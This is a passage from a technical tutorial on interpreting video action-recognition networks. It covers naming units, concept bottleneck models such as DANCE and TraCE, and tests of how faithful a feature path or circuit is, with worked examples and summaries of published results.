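Patching can show that a channel raises the score for "running", but not whether the channel responds to legs, to a running track or to the movement itself. A classifier that relies on the track may fail on someone running through a supermarket, so an analyst needs evidence for the label assigned to each channel on a path. This evidence is hard to get because the people, places and movements associated with an action usually appear together.

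### The clips that activate a unit most

The simplest way to name a unit is to run the model on many clips, sort them by the unit's activity and look for what the top ones have in common. If they all show running and most also show a track, "track" fits the unit as well as "running" does. Monfort, Pan and colleagues (2019), in *Multi-Moments in Time*, found that their network associated crawling with babies, because most of the crawling videos in their dataset show babies. If a unit's top clips show babies crawling, the analyst can't tell from those clips whether it responds to the babies or the crawling.

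People may also accept a name that fits poorly. Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested for this with 50 participants in *TraCE*, which presents a classifier built from named concepts. Each participant saw a concept with the four clips that activated it most, and rated from 1 to 5 how well the concept matched the motion. In a control condition, the researchers paired the same clips with a random concept.

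| How the concept is shown | Matching concept | Random concept |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectories of moving points | 4.22 | 2.67 |
| Sequences of human poses | 2.52 | 2.55 |
| Descriptions in words | 2.27 | 1.86 |

Participants rated random pose sequences as highly as the matching ones. The researchers attribute this to the clips, many of which show simple, repetitive movements with similar poses. *Disentangled Concepts Speak Louder Than Words* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study of pose concepts, reported an average rating of 4.3. The two studies used different clips, and the earlier one describes no random control, so it is hard to tell how much of the 4.3 reflects a real match. An analyst can run the same control on a feature path by showing viewers a unit's top clips with the proposed name and with another unit's name.

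### Overlap with labelled regions

Network Dissection replaces the viewer's judgement with a measurement. It uses pictures in which people have outlined objects, scenes, parts, materials and textures. For each unit, the method marks where the activation map is high and compares this region A with each labelled region B:

`IoU = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|`

Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of positions a unit and a label share, divided by the number covered by either. The unit is named after the label with the highest IoU. For example, if a unit is active at 100 positions and the label "track" covers 140 positions, 80 of them shared with the unit, the IoU is 80/160 = 0.5. The label "running" covers 50 positions and shares 40, so its IoU is 40/110 = 0.36. The unit is therefore named "track", but it would have been named "running" if nobody had labelled tracks.

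Monfort and colleagues added actions to the labels. They took the middle frame of 500 videos per class from three action datasets, asked crowd workers whether the action was visible, and had them mark the regions that mattered most for recognising it. This produced 67,468 pictures covering 549 actions. They then named the 2,048 units in the last block of a ResNet-50 trained on their videos:

| Labels | Different names used | Units named |
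|---|---|---|
| Original, without actions | 185 | 1,351 |
| Actions only | 140 | 1,995 |
| Both | 211 | 2,023 |

Adding the actions changed the main label of 953 units, although the network was the same. One unit went from "bubbly", a texture, to "surfing". The new label had the higher overlap, but the unit might still respond to foam. All the action regions come from single frames, and the workers discarded frames in which they couldn't see the action. "Surfing" therefore means something that looks like surfing in a still picture, so the label isn't evidence that the unit detects movement.

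To see how the named units affect the output, Monfort and colleagues also set a unit named "highway" to 1 and everything else, including the constants, to 0. The highest-scoring actions were hitchhiking, towing, swerving, riding and driving. If the unit feeds the classifier directly, these scores are its class weights, so they show which actions a highway scene would support but not how often the network uses the unit. In a related network, units named after actions appeared mainly in the last block. Units for objects and scenes also emerged, although the network had learned only to classify actions.

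### Synthesised inputs

An analyst can also generate a clip that activates the unit as strongly as possible. Starting from noise, the method changes the pixels step by step to increase

`a(x) − λ · R(x)`

where a(x) is the unit's activity on clip x and R(x) is a penalty for unnatural features, such as abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. The result doesn't inherit the coincidences of a dataset. A track will appear in it only if a track, or something like it, raises the unit's activity.

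For video, the penalty can also cover changes between frames. If a strong penalty on these changes barely lowers the highest activity the method can reach, the unit doesn't need movement. However, the generated clips are often hard to recognise, and a different penalty can produce a different clip for the same unit. In *Interpreting Video Features*, Mänttäri, Broomé and colleagues (2020) credit Feichtenhofer and colleagues with the first work of this kind on video networks. Feichtenhofer's group found that units in later layers respond most to higher-level actions.

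### Finding the frames that matter

Mänttäri and colleagues developed a way to find the moments on which a classification depends. Their method learns a mask with one value between 0 and 1 for each frame. A value of 1 replaces the frame with the one before it, and values in between blend the two:

`x̃_t = (1 − m_t) · x_t + m_t · x̃_(t−1)`

If the mask is 1 for frames 5 to 8, for example, all four become copies of frame 4. The method then adjusts the mask by gradient descent to minimise

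`L = λ₁ · Σ_t m_t + λ₂ · TV(m) + F_c`

F_c is the class score on the altered clip. The sum penalises long masks, and TV(m), the total variation, penalises masks that switch on and off repeatedly. The result is a short stretch of frames that, when frozen, lowers the score as much as possible. To study a single unit, an analyst can replace F_c with the unit's activity.

Playing the selected frames backwards instead of freezing them tests whether their order matters. In one clip of two objects moving apart, the 3D network I3D gave the correct class a probability of 0.994. Freezing the selected frames lowered it to 0.083, but reversing them lowered it only to 0.856. The classification depended on change between those frames but little on their order, perhaps because the rest of the clip still ran forwards. For a clapping clip, freezing lowered the probability from 0.999 to 0.026, while reversal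 left it at 0.999. Clapping looks much the same in both directions, so even a unit that detects the clapping motion would respond similarly to reversed frames, which means that only a drop under reversal is informative.

Freezing also removes anything visible only in the frozen frames. If a ball enters the picture in frame 6, freezing frames 5 to 8 hides it in those frames, and the drop may come from the missing ball rather than the missing movement.

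On Something-Something-v2, the masks for I3D covered an average of 6.2 of 16 frames, compared with 9.9 for a recurrent network, which processes the frames in order and carries information forward. Mänttäri and colleagues infer that I3D reacts to shorter events. The optimisation that finds the masks usually ended at a lower loss for I3D, so it may account for some of the difference.

They also reversed entire test clips. I3D's F1 score, a measure that combines precision and recall, fell from 0.43 to 0.09 on Something-Something-v2, but only from 0.86 to 0.80 on KTH, a dataset of six actions such as boxing, waving and walking. They attribute the small drop on KTH to distinctive still features. That may be right, but several of these actions repeat in cycles that look much the same in reverse, so a network that relied on movement could also have kept most of its score.

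### Concepts cut from clips in 3D networks

In *Spatial-temporal Concept based Explanation of 3D ConvNets* (2023), Ji, Wang and Kato look for units that a person can name more easily than a single channel. Their method works on one class at a time:

1. Divide each video into 15, 50 and 80 connected space-time regions, called supervoxels, and remove near-duplicates.
2. Put each supervoxel on a grey background and record the activity it produces in one of the network's last layers.
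3. Group similar supervoxels into 25 clusters and keep the 40 nearest to each centre. Each cluster is a concept.
4. Find a direction for each concept with a linear classifier, as in a Visual Concept Connectome, but with random videos in place of random images.
5. Score the concept by the share of the class's videos in which a small step along this direction raises the class logit.

Like the connectome's link weights, the last step counts only the sign of each effect, so a concept with a tiny positive effect on every video gets the maximum score of 1. For the class "bending back", the top two concepts scored 0.94 and 0.89 and showed body parts and the bending movement. The bottom two scored about 0.25 and showed mostly background.

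To test the scores, Ji and colleagues started from blank videos and added supervoxels one concept at a time. They used 480 test videos from ten Kinetics-700 classes, so guessing would be right about 10% of the time. The table shows the accuracy of three 3D networks.

| Network | Concepts added | Highest scores | Random | Lowest scores | Whole video |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C3D | 1 | 22.3% | 21.9% | 23.3% | 79.6% |
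| | 5 | 58.5% | 55.8% | 52.3% | |
| R3D-18 | 1 | 11.7% | 10.6% | 9.8% | 75.6% |
| | 5 | 46.7% | 41.3% | 41.5% | |
| I3D | 1 | 23.3% | 25.8% | 25.4% | 85.6% |
| | 5 | 61.9% | 56.7% | 55.8% | |

A single top-ranked concept did no better than a random one in I3D, and the differences in the other two networks amounted to a few videos. Five top-ranked concepts beat five random ones by 3 to 5 percentage points, or 13 to 26 videos. Removing concepts gave a similar result. R3D-18's accuracy was 24.4% after the top five were removed from whole videos and 28.1% after five random ones were removed. Most of the drop therefore came from removing large parts of the video, although Ji and colleagues present the 24.4% figure as strong evidence for the ranking.

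The ranking worked better on KTH, whose videos have low resolution and plain backgrounds. With larger segments and 15 concepts per class, C3D reached 35.5% accuracy using only the top-ranked concept, compared with 27.7% using a random concept and 22.9% using the lowest-ranked one.

A supervoxel contains both an object and its movement, so concepts built from supervoxels are easy to recognise but don't separate the two. A cluster of bending torsos could represent torsos or bending, and the importance score is the same either way.

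### Five versions of the same clip

To tell whether a unit stands for an object, a scene or a motion, an analyst can change one aspect of a clip at a time and measure the unit's mean activity on each version. The clips resemble the contrast pairs used for activation patching, but the analyst only records the unit's activity and doesn't copy activations between runs.

- **Original.** The unaltered clip.
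- **Frozen.** One frame repeated for the length of the clip.
- **Shuffled.** The same frames in random order.
- **New background.** The people and the objects they handle, placed in a different scene.
- **Person removed.** The same scene, with the gap filled in.

Suppose the 20 clips that most activate a unit all show running. On a separate set of running clips, its mean activity is 10. It falls to 9 when the clips are still but to 3 when the background changes. In spite of its top clips, this is a scene unit, and it probably responds to running tracks. Other invented results point to other names:

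| Original | Frozen | Shuffled | New background | Person removed | Likely name |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 9 | 3 | 9 | Scene |
| 10 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 2 | Person or body part |
| 10 | 9 | 9 | 3 | 3 | Person in a particular scene |
| 10 | 2 | 9 | 9 | 2 | Change, in any order |
| 10 | 2 | 3 | 9 | 2 | Movement in a particular order |
| 10 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 9 | Camera movement |

Replacing the background lowers the camera unit's activity if the new scene doesn't move with the camera, so without the frozen and shuffled versions, this unit would look like a scene unit. Removing the person also removes the person's movement, so that version alone can't show whether a unit stands for legs or for running.

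The numbers need a baseline. If the unit averages 2 on unrelated clips, the share of its response that an edit removes is

`(original − edited) / (original − baseline)`

For the scene unit, a new background removes 7/8, or 88%, and freezing removes 1/8, or 13%.

The analyst shouldn't test the unit on the clips that activated it most, because those were chosen for their extreme activations, which almost any edit will lower. The analyst should also freeze each clip at many different frames in turn. A unit for "hand on the left" is active in only part of a clip in which a hand moves from left to right, so freezing a late frame would deactivate it and make it look like a motion unit. Averaged over all frames, the frozen clips should activate it about as much as the original.

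To check whether the artificial edges around a pasted person affect the unit, the analyst can paste the runner onto another running track. If activity stays near 9 there but falls to 3 when the runner is pasted into a kitchen, the scene caused the drop. Shuffling frames also introduces artifacts, because it creates sudden jumps that can excite a unit that responds to rapid change. Shuffling blocks of four frames creates fewer jumps but preserves the order within each block.

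### Classifiers built from named concepts

A concept bottleneck model avoids naming units afterwards by training them to match chosen concepts. An encoder turns the clip into a vector x, a concept layer turns x into one score per concept, and a linear classifier computes the class logits from these scores alone:

`z = W_C · x`
`logits = W_A · z`

A concept's contribution to a class is its score times its weight for that class, as in the last layer of the toy networks. The model uses the concepts to make its prediction, as HIPE does with its prototypes.

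Because movements are harder to describe in words than objects and scenes, *Disentangled Concepts Speak Louder Than Words* defines its motion concepts as sequences of human poses. Its model, DANCE, takes the same approach as *PCBEAR* (2025), an earlier paper from the same group. An algorithm extracts the positions of a person's joints from short clips and groups similar sequences. A language model proposes objects and scenes for each class, and a model that matches videos with text estimates how well they fit each video. These estimates replace human labels in training the concept layer.

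Poses leave out everything that isn't a human body. TraCE, from several of the same researchers, follows moving points instead. An optical flow model estimates how far each pixel moves from one frame to the next, and TraCE adds up these steps:

`p_(r+1) = p_r + F_r(p_r)`

where p_r is the point's position in frame r and F_r is the estimated flow. The method discards points in the background and points that barely move, then clusters the remaining trajectories. Because it stores steps rather than positions, a cup that slides 3 pixels to the right in each frame and a hand that does the same have identical trajectories. Both count as the same concept, wherever they are in the picture. A camera turning to the left can produce this trajectory too, and Lee, Hong and colleagues acknowledge that their method can mix the two kinds of movement.

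On clips with hands and objects marked with boxes, trajectories from the ten concepts that contributed most fell inside 64.5% of the hand boxes and 63.5% of the object boxes. The figures for DANCE were 42.3% and 7.6%, as expected, since its motion concepts cover only bodies.

The concept layer costs little accuracy. All three models in this table, from *TraCE*, use the same frozen VideoMAE encoder:

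| Dataset | Unconstrained | DANCE | TraCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| NTU RGB+D Mutual (interactions between people) | 99.7% | 97.1% | 97.4% |
| Chiral SSv2 (pairs of opposite actions) | 86.6% | 81.7% | 84.9% |
| UCF-101 | 89.8% | 89.0% | 89.0% |
| KTH | 91.1% | 91.3% | 91.8% |
| Average | 91.8% | 89.8% | 90.8% |

In Lee, Lee and colleagues' own tests, DANCE was slightly more accurate than the unconstrained model on two datasets and less accurate on the other two, by 0.9 and 2.8 points.

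These accuracies require a fairly large number of concepts. When Lee, Hong and colleagues limited TraCE to an average of 25 concepts per class on Chiral SSv2, accuracy in a single run was 83.8%, almost the same as without the limit. It fell to 77.2% with ten concepts and to 67.7% with five, which is about as many as a reader can take in at once. A list of the top three contributions is easy to read but may leave out much of what decided the classification.

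Yoshiyama, Wang and Nakashima (2026), in *Drop the Details, Get the Gist*, extend the approach to videos with several steps. They score the concepts separately in each segment and feed the sequence of scores into a transformer. On cooking and household videos, coarse concepts were enough to classify the activity. This preserves the order of events, but a transformer doesn't simply add up its inputs, so each concept's contribution again has to be estimated.

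### Do the built-in names fit?

A unit trained to detect rightward movement may not detect it. Lee, Hong and colleagues gave each trajectory concept a fixed direction label, taken from the typical trajectory in its cluster, and checked the labels on 572 clips with a known direction of movement. The most active concept had the correct direction in 67.5% of clips, compared with 25% for guessing. When they reversed the clips, the model's predicted direction reversed as expected in 79.2% of cases overall, but in only 55.8% of clips with upward movement.

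They then set concepts to zero, removing the same number of concepts from each clip in all three conditions:

| Concepts removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 81.1% |
| Correct direction | 56.9% |
| Opposite direction | 82.2% |
| Random, excluding the correct direction | 82.1% |

This is strong evidence for the direction names, because it links what the concepts represent to what they do. It doesn't support the finer distinctions between trajectories with the same direction, or the object and scene names.

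There is reason to doubt the object and scene names. Using only object and scene concepts, TraCE still reached 74.6% on Chiral SSv2, compared with 80.7% for trajectories alone and 84.2% for all three. That seems high for a dataset built around opposite movements. Possibly the object scores leak information about movement. They are linear readouts of a video encoder trained on movement, so a score called "bottle" can also carry a little information about direction, which the classifier can combine across hundreds of scores.

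Other results in the same paper fit this explanation. Five language models each proposed a set of objects and scenes. The smallest set, with 152 concepts, gave 61.5%, while three sets of more than 1,000 gave 74.6% to 77.7%. Some of the models also listed actions among the objects. However, the most active object and scene concepts kept much the same meaning when the researchers reversed the clips, so any leakage is probably in small differences between scores.

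### Static bias in current models

Because of leakage, the 74.6% is better read as an upper limit on what still evidence contributes in this model than as a measure of static bias, the reliance on what a single frame can show. Tests that remove or change the evidence measure that bias more directly.

When Lee, Hong and colleagues set the five trajectory concepts that contributed most to each classification to zero, 48.7% of predictions changed on Chiral SSv2, 35.1% on KTH, 15.9% on UCF-101 and 7.0% on NTU RGB+D Mutual. Removing five random trajectory concepts changed at most 3.7%. They attribute the low figure for UCF-101 to objects and scenes that already identify many of its classes, and the lower one for NTU RGB+D Mutual to several trajectories that carry the same evidence. Both explanations are plausible, but the test can't distinguish them. Removing all the trajectory concepts at once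 would distinguish them, because only objects and scenes could then support the classification.

Clips with replaced backgrounds show the bias more clearly. Lee, Lee and colleagues trained DANCE on UCF-101 and tested it on a version with altered backgrounds. In volleyball clips, a suitable motion concept was active, but the classifier gave it a weight of zero for "volleyball spiking". Changing this one weight to 1 corrected 98 errors and introduced one, raising overall accuracy from 84.0% to 86.5%. The classifier had learned to ignore the movement the encoder recorded, presumably because other cues were enough on the original videos. If the researchers found the weight by examining the same test clips, the gain would be smaller on new ones.

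Testing on new objects can also reveal the bias. On test clips with kinds of object absent from the classifier's training clips, a version of TraCE with only trajectory concepts reached 94.4% accuracy, compared with 89.5% for the unconstrained classifier. Part of the unconstrained classifier's accuracy therefore seems to depend on familiar objects. However, both used an encoder already fine-tuned on Something-Something-v2, so the objects may have been new only to the classifier on top.

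Individual errors illustrate the bias. DANCE classified a cricket shot as table tennis largely because of the scene concept "table tennis club", and TraCE classified a clip of something being pushed as "opening bottle" because of the object concept "bottle cap". In both cases, switching off the concept corrected the classification.

### What a concept model reveals about an ordinary one

The contributions in a concept bottleneck model account exactly for the last step, from concept scores to class score, but they don't explain how the encoder computed the concept scores. In TraCE, twelve transformer blocks come before the concept layer, so a feature path traced back from the class score has covered only one step when it reaches "bottle cap". Tracing the concept further back requires the same methods as in any other transformer.

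An unconstrained classifier on the same encoder receives the same vector x, so a successful concept layer shows that information about rightward movement, for example, is available to both, but not that both use it. Suppose x contains one value for a swimming stroke and one for a pool, and the two values always match in the training videos. A classifier that uses only the stroke and one that uses only the pool will have identical accuracy on similar videos, but their outputs will differ on a video of a person swimming in a river.

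The similar accuracies in the table above are therefore weak evidence that the models decide for the same reasons. Testing both on clips with frozen frames, new backgrounds and people removed would be more informative. If their scores fall on the same clips and by similar amounts, the concept model is a reasonable source of hypotheses about the ordinary one. If only the ordinary model fails on the clips set in a river, its path probably includes a pool feature that the concept model's path lacks.

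## Testing whether a path is faithful to the model

A feature path is faithful to the extent that it matches what the model computes. One experiment can't establish this, because a path makes several claims at once: that the model needs these units, that they are enough to produce the score, and that the links between them carry the effect. An analyst can test the claims in this order:

1. Remove the path. If the score falls, the model needs at least part of the path on these clips (necessity).
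2. Run the path alone. If the score survives with everything else switched off, the path is enough to produce it (sufficiency).
3. Compare the path with random paths of equal size. A clear lead shows that the selection found something special.
4. Trace a copy of the model with randomised weights. If the picture changes, the original picture depended on what the model had learned.
5. Cut one link and leave both of its units intact. If the later unit weakens, it builds on the earlier one.
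6. Repeat the trace on new clips, with new seeds and thresholds. Agreement shows that the path is not an accident of one setting.
7. Predict the effect of an edit before making it. Correct predictions show that the path holds beyond the data that produced it.

The published evidence on these tests comes from image classifiers, language models and toy networks, but the tests themselves apply equally to video.

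### Removing the path and running it alone

Suppose the logit for "washing hands" is 10 on one clip and falls to 2 when the analyst removes every unit the trace could have selected. Those units account for 8 points. If the path alone reaches 8, its faithfulness score is

`(path alone − everything removed) / (full model − everything removed) = (8 − 2) / (10 − 2) = 0.75`

Barez and colleagues also give a simpler measure of sufficiency, the path's result divided by the full model's. This ratio works for accuracy, which has a natural zero, but not for logits. In the example, the ratio is 0.8 for the path and would be 0.2 for an empty path. Adding 90 to every logit would raise the path's ratio to 0.98, even though the probabilities would not change and the normalised score would stay at 0.75.

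Suppose that removing the path, with everything else running, lowers the logit from 10 to 6. The drop is (10 − 6)/8, or half of what the units supply. In the same run, the rest of the network adds 4 points to the floor of 2 by itself. The path alone adds 6. These sum to 10 points, but the units supply only 8 in total, so the path and the rest have a net overlap of 2 points that either can supply. If each had added only 1 point by itself, the other 6 would have depended on both running together.

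Reporting only one of the two tests hides such cases. According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and typically explains 60–80% of the variance in a behaviour.

Normalised scores can also become extreme when the denominator is close to zero. On a second clip, the full model might reach 5.1, the floor 5.0 and the path alone 5.5, which gives a score of 5 and an average of 2.9 over the two clips. Dividing the summed numerators by the summed denominators gives 6.5/8.1, or 0.80, which is far more sensible. A score above 1 is still worth reporting, because it means that the analyst has removed units that were lowering the class score.

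A test of whether a path is sufficient for a prediction has to switch off the rest of the network. Suhail, Anand and Sethi (2025), in *EXP-CAM*, describe an image method that learns to mask as many pixels as possible while preserving the classification, then graphs the channels most active on the masked image. They claim that this graph is sufficient for the prediction. In their example, a picture of a dog keeps about 5% of its pixels, and the classifier's confidence rises from 0.26 to 0.53. This shows that the whole network can classify the picture from the remaining pixels, but not that the channels in the graph could do so without the others. The links in the graph also use absolute weights, so a channel that lowers the class score can look like one that raises it.

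### Random paths of the same size

If a random path of equal size reaches a logit of 7, its score is (7 − 2)/(10 − 2) = 0.625. Careful selection then accounts for only 0.125 of the original 0.75. The rest comes from the network still working when a large part of it is missing.

The random paths should have the same number of units in each layer as the traced path, since a single layer with too few units can block the signal from all earlier layers. The units should also be similarly active. If most channels in a layer are silent on a given clip, a random selection will include many silent ones, and showing that the traced path does better proves little. One random path isn't enough, but with 100 the analyst can report how many did as well as the traced path.

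### Units that can replace each other

Redundancy can make an important unit look useless. Let a and b be two units that detect hands, and let the output be

`y = min(1, a + b)`

When both are at 1, the results of switching them off are:

| Units running | y |
|---|---|
| a and b | 1 |
| a only | 1 |
| b only | 1 |
| Neither | 0 |

Suppose two units each have a value of 1, and the output is their sum, capped at 1. Removing either unit alone doesn't change the output, so single removals give each a contribution of 0. The gradient is also 0, because the sum of 2 is above the cap. Integrated gradients from a baseline of zero give each unit 0.5, because the output rises as the units go from 0 to 0.5 and then stays level.

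Suppose a model can classify an action using either unit a or unit b. A path that contains only one of them is sufficient but not necessary, while a path that contains both is sufficient and necessary. An analyst who removes one unit and sees no change can conclude only that the model doesn't need that unit while the others are running.

The remedy is to remove units in groups. Forty units form only 780 pairs, few enough to test individually, but larger groups soon become too numerous to test them all. Randomly masking many units at once, as in the CRIS ranking for video transformers, tests a sample of these larger groups instead.

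### What to put in place of a removed unit

Setting a unit to zero can activate units that were inactive. Suppose a "dry towel" unit computes ReLU(fabric − 0.5 · water), and on one clip fabric is 1 and water is 3. The sum is −0.5, so the unit outputs 0. Zeroing the water unit raises the towel unit's output to 1. Later layers then receive activity for "dry towel" together with activity for splashes and wet hands, a combination that may never have occurred in training.

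This problem affects paths found by pruning, which removes units as long as the output stays the same. *Distilling Critical Paths in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) describes a path for one class that keeps the general early layers but only the class-related neurons in later layers. This path can run as a small network of its own. Another group reported that about 87% of the neurons in the image network VGG-16 could be removed without changing a prediction.

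Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways*, showed that such a path may not contain the neurons the network used. They built a deliberately bad pruning algorithm that always removes the least important active neuron and never an inactive one. They ran it on VGG-16 with 1,000 images and kept 10% of the neurons. About 69% of the neurons kept had been inactive before pruning and became active only because of it.

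That figure shows what the pruning objective permits, since an ordinary algorithm wouldn't search for inactive neurons. But the pruning method from 2018 also selected some. When it started with every neuron fully switched on, about 8% of the neurons it selected had originally been inactive. An analyst can easily check for this by counting how many of a path's units are active when the whole model runs.

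Khakzar and colleagues recommend selecting neurons by contribution instead, using gradient times activation or integrated gradients. Both give an inactive neuron a contribution of 0. To compare these paths with pruned ones, they restricted the network to each path and generated pictures that maximised its response. For a picture of figs, the contribution-based paths produced figs even with 98% of the neurons removed, while most of the pruned paths produced something like noise.

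Their rule misses inactive units that matter, such as the earlier "dry scene" unit. An inactive unit contributes nothing only if its baseline value is also zero, and a dry clip would give this unit a nonzero baseline.

Instead of setting a unit's activity to zero, researchers commonly replace it with one of two values. The first is the unit's average over many clips, which has a typical strength but may not match any real clip. For a motion unit, averaging over clips with different timing also blurs when the movement happens. The second is the unit's activity in a counterpart clip, such as one showing the same sink without the hands. The model has produced every value substituted this way, but combining values from two clips may still create a pattern it has never produced.

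The replacement also changes what the faithfulness score measures. In this invented example, the full logit is always 10:

| Replacement | Everything replaced | Path alone | Score | Change in score if the path's logit is off by 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 2 | 8 | 0.75 | 0.06 |
| Average over clips | 4 | 9 | 0.83 | 0.08 |
| Counterpart clip | 7 | 9 | 0.67 | 0.17 |

With the counterpart, the sink still contributes to the floor of 7, so the score measures only what the hands add. The three rows in the table measure different things, so the lowest score doesn't mean that the path is worst by that test. The smaller denominator also makes the score more sensitive to noise.

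Another approach is to retrain the model so that it adapts to the removals. To test heatmaps this way, Khakzar and colleagues deleted the highest-ranked pixels from the training pictures, trained a new network, and checked whether accuracy fell. This took 105 training runs, so they left out ImageNet, their largest dataset. The test shows whether the deleted pixels carry information about the class that is hard to find elsewhere. It can't show what the original model used, because the retrained one may have learned to rely on other evidence.

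### Tracing a model with randomised weights

Some methods produce nearly the same heatmap for a network that has learned nothing as for a trained one, so a convincing outline of the object isn't enough to show that a heatmap explains the model. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) describes a test for this problem. The analyst replaces the trained weights with random numbers, one layer at a time from the last to the first, and compares each new heatmap with the original. If the heatmap hardly changes, it doesn't explain the trained model.

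Khakzar and colleagues list several methods that fail. One is guided backpropagation, whose sharp pictures they say merely reconstruct the image. Another is the version of relevance propagation that passes relevance only along positive contributions, so a path traced with it needs this check before anyone trusts its overlays.

Khakzar and colleagues later ran the randomisation test on ResNet-50. The heatmap method Grad-CAM seemed sensitive to randomisation, but they caution that the comparison is unfair because its maps have so few values. The late-layer overlays of 3D networks are similarly coarse, so comparing the lists of selected channels is safer than comparing the overlays.

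The faithfulness score is not much use for telling a trained model from an untrained copy. The untrained copy also has a logit, and the channels that contribute most to it will usually score higher than randomly chosen ones. The features on the path should differ between the two models, however. If an analyst traces the untrained copy and still finds "hands", "tap" and "moving water", those names come from the clips or from the analyst.

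A quick first version of this test is to randomise only the class weights. After that, a path for "washing hands" should start from different channels. A method that chooses channels by activity alone fails, because the class weights don't affect activity. The channel ranking in *EXP-CAM* has this weakness for any given masked picture, although the classifier does influence the mask.

### Cutting one link

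Removing a unit affects everything it feeds, so removal can't confirm a particular link. Suppose a water channel with an activity of 1.5 feeds a washing unit through a weight of 0.8, supplying 1.2 of that unit's total of 3.0. The washing unit has a class weight of 1.

To cut the link, the analyst removes only the 1.2 that the water channel adds to the washing unit and leaves the channel's input to all other units unchanged. The washing unit falls from 3.0 to 1.8, and the logit falls by 1.2. If removing the whole channel lowers the logit by 3.0, then only 40% of the channel's effect passes through the washing unit. A path that shows this link as the channel's only route to the output omits the other 60%.

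In a 3D convolutional network, an analyst cuts a link by setting one slice of one kernel to zero. In a transformer, the analyst can patch the link, as Żukowska and colleagues did, by replacing its value with an average or with the value from a counterpart clip.

If the later unit doesn't change, the link is wrong, even if both units matter to the output. If the later unit weakens but the logit stays the same, the link exists but isn't needed for the score on that clip. The published validation of Visual Concept Connectomes didn't cut any links, so it couldn't distinguish these cases.

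### New clips, seeds and thresholds

An analyst who selects a path and tests it on the same clips will overestimate how faithful it is. The analyst should therefore select the path on half of the clips and test it on the other half. It is also useful to test the path on clips with small changes that leave the action the same, such as starting three frames later or cropping differently. Mirroring works for "washing hands" but not for "pushing something from left to right", where it changes the correct label.

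If the tracing method involves randomness, as in clustering or training a sparse autoencoder, rerunning it with a new seed should give much the same path. Retraining the classifier with a new seed creates a different model, so its path may differ even if both traces are correct.

Barez and colleagues suggest measuring sensitivity to the threshold by dividing the range of results by their average. If a path scores 0.75, 0.70 and 0.45 at three reasonable thresholds, the sensitivity is 0.30/0.63, or 0.47, and quoting only the 0.75 would be misleading. The check is especially important for the min-max rule in Class Feature Pyramids, where one extreme channel can move many others across the threshold.

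Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, turned this kind of repetition into a mathematical guarantee. In their main experiments they took 50 pictures of a class and repeated three steps 1,000 times:

1. Delete each picture with a probability of 0.6, which leaves about 20.
2. Run an ordinary circuit search on the remaining pictures.
3. Record which channels it selects.

A channel enters the certified circuit if the results show, with high statistical confidence, that the search selects it more than 95% of the time. If the search leaves it out more than 95% of the time, the method certifies that it doesn't belong. In all other cases the method abstains, and the channel stays out of the circuit.

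The guarantee follows from the deletions. If someone changes one of the 50 pictures, there is a 60% chance that the changed picture is deleted anyway, in which case the search gives the same result as before. The change can therefore affect at most 40% of the searches. A channel selected 95% of the time would still be selected at least 55% of the time, which is a majority. In general, the number of changes r that a channel can withstand is

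`r = ⌊ log(1.5 − τ) / log p ⌋`

where τ is the required share, p is the deletion probability and the brackets mean rounding down. With τ = 0.95 and p = 0.6 the formula gives 1.17, so r is 1. The guarantee covers adding, removing or swapping any one picture, with 99.9% confidence.

Anani and colleagues state that the certified circuit provably stays the same under such a change. Their proof supports the slightly weaker claim that each certified channel keeps its majority. A channel with a 55% share would still have a majority but miss the 95% requirement, so on the changed dataset the method might abstain on it and drop it from the circuit.

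To test the circuits, they set all other channels to zero and measured accuracy on pictures of the circuit's class. These are the results for the image network ResNet-101, with the share of channels kept in brackets:

| Pictures | Full model | Ordinary circuit | Certified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 78% | 83% (70%) | 95% (34%) |
| ImageNet-A, chosen to fool classifiers | 7% | 60% (40%) | 94% (34%) |
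| ImageNet-O, objects outside the label set | 81% | 93% (70%) | 98% (42%) |

The certified circuits are smaller and more accurate. They are also very stable, with an average overlap of 0.973 between pairs of circuits for the same class across 40 seeds. A simple majority vote over the same 1,000 searches gave lower accuracy than the strict threshold, so averaging alone does not explain the gain in accuracy. Because the searches can share stored results, the procedure takes only about 2.4 times as long as one search.

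However, a circuit that is more accurate than its model is not faithful to it in the usual sense. On ImageNet-A, the circuits and the full model must give different answers on at least 87% of the pictures. Their answers must also differ on at least 17% of the pictures in ordinary ImageNet, where the researchers tested the circuits on the same pictures they had used to find them.

As with the class circuits for image transformers, the accuracy also covers only one class per circuit, so a circuit could score perfectly by always giving the same answer. The ImageNet-O pictures show objects that belong to none of the model's classes, so if "correct" there means giving the circuit's own class, the 98% result suggests that the circuits give that answer indiscriminately rather than recognize the class. Running each circuit on pictures of other classes would show whether it does this.

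The circuit for "digital watch" shows why a cleaner circuit may be less faithful. The certified channels respond to dials and watch faces, while many of the channels on which the method abstained respond to hands and wrists. Anani and colleagues regard the hand and wrist channels as spurious. But if the classifier uses wrists to recognise watches, leaving those channels out makes the circuit a less accurate account of the classifier, even though it makes a better watch detector. The abstained channels may therefore be the most interesting part of the result for someone investigating static bias in a video model.

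The benefits were also much smaller for a transformer. On ViT-B/16, the best accuracy of certified and ordinary circuits differed by at most 2 percentage points.

Stronger guarantees require more data. A guarantee that withstands 59 changes requires deleting 99% of the pictures each time, which often leaves none if there are only 50. The method worked with 1,000 pictures per class, and the certified circuits still beat the ordinary ones. Something-Something-v2 has about 970 training clips per class on average, so guarantees of similar strength may be possible for video.

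### Predicting the effect of an edit

The last test resembles an ordinary scientific prediction. The analyst uses the path to write down how much each edit will change the score, then makes the edits. The edits can change the clip, for example by painting out the tap, or change the model's activity directly. Here are four invented results for "washing hands":

| Edit | Predicted drop | Measured drop |
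|---|---|---|
| Paint out the tap | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Freeze the water | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| Replace the tiles | 0 | 0.1 |
| Paint out the hands | 3.0 | 1.2 |

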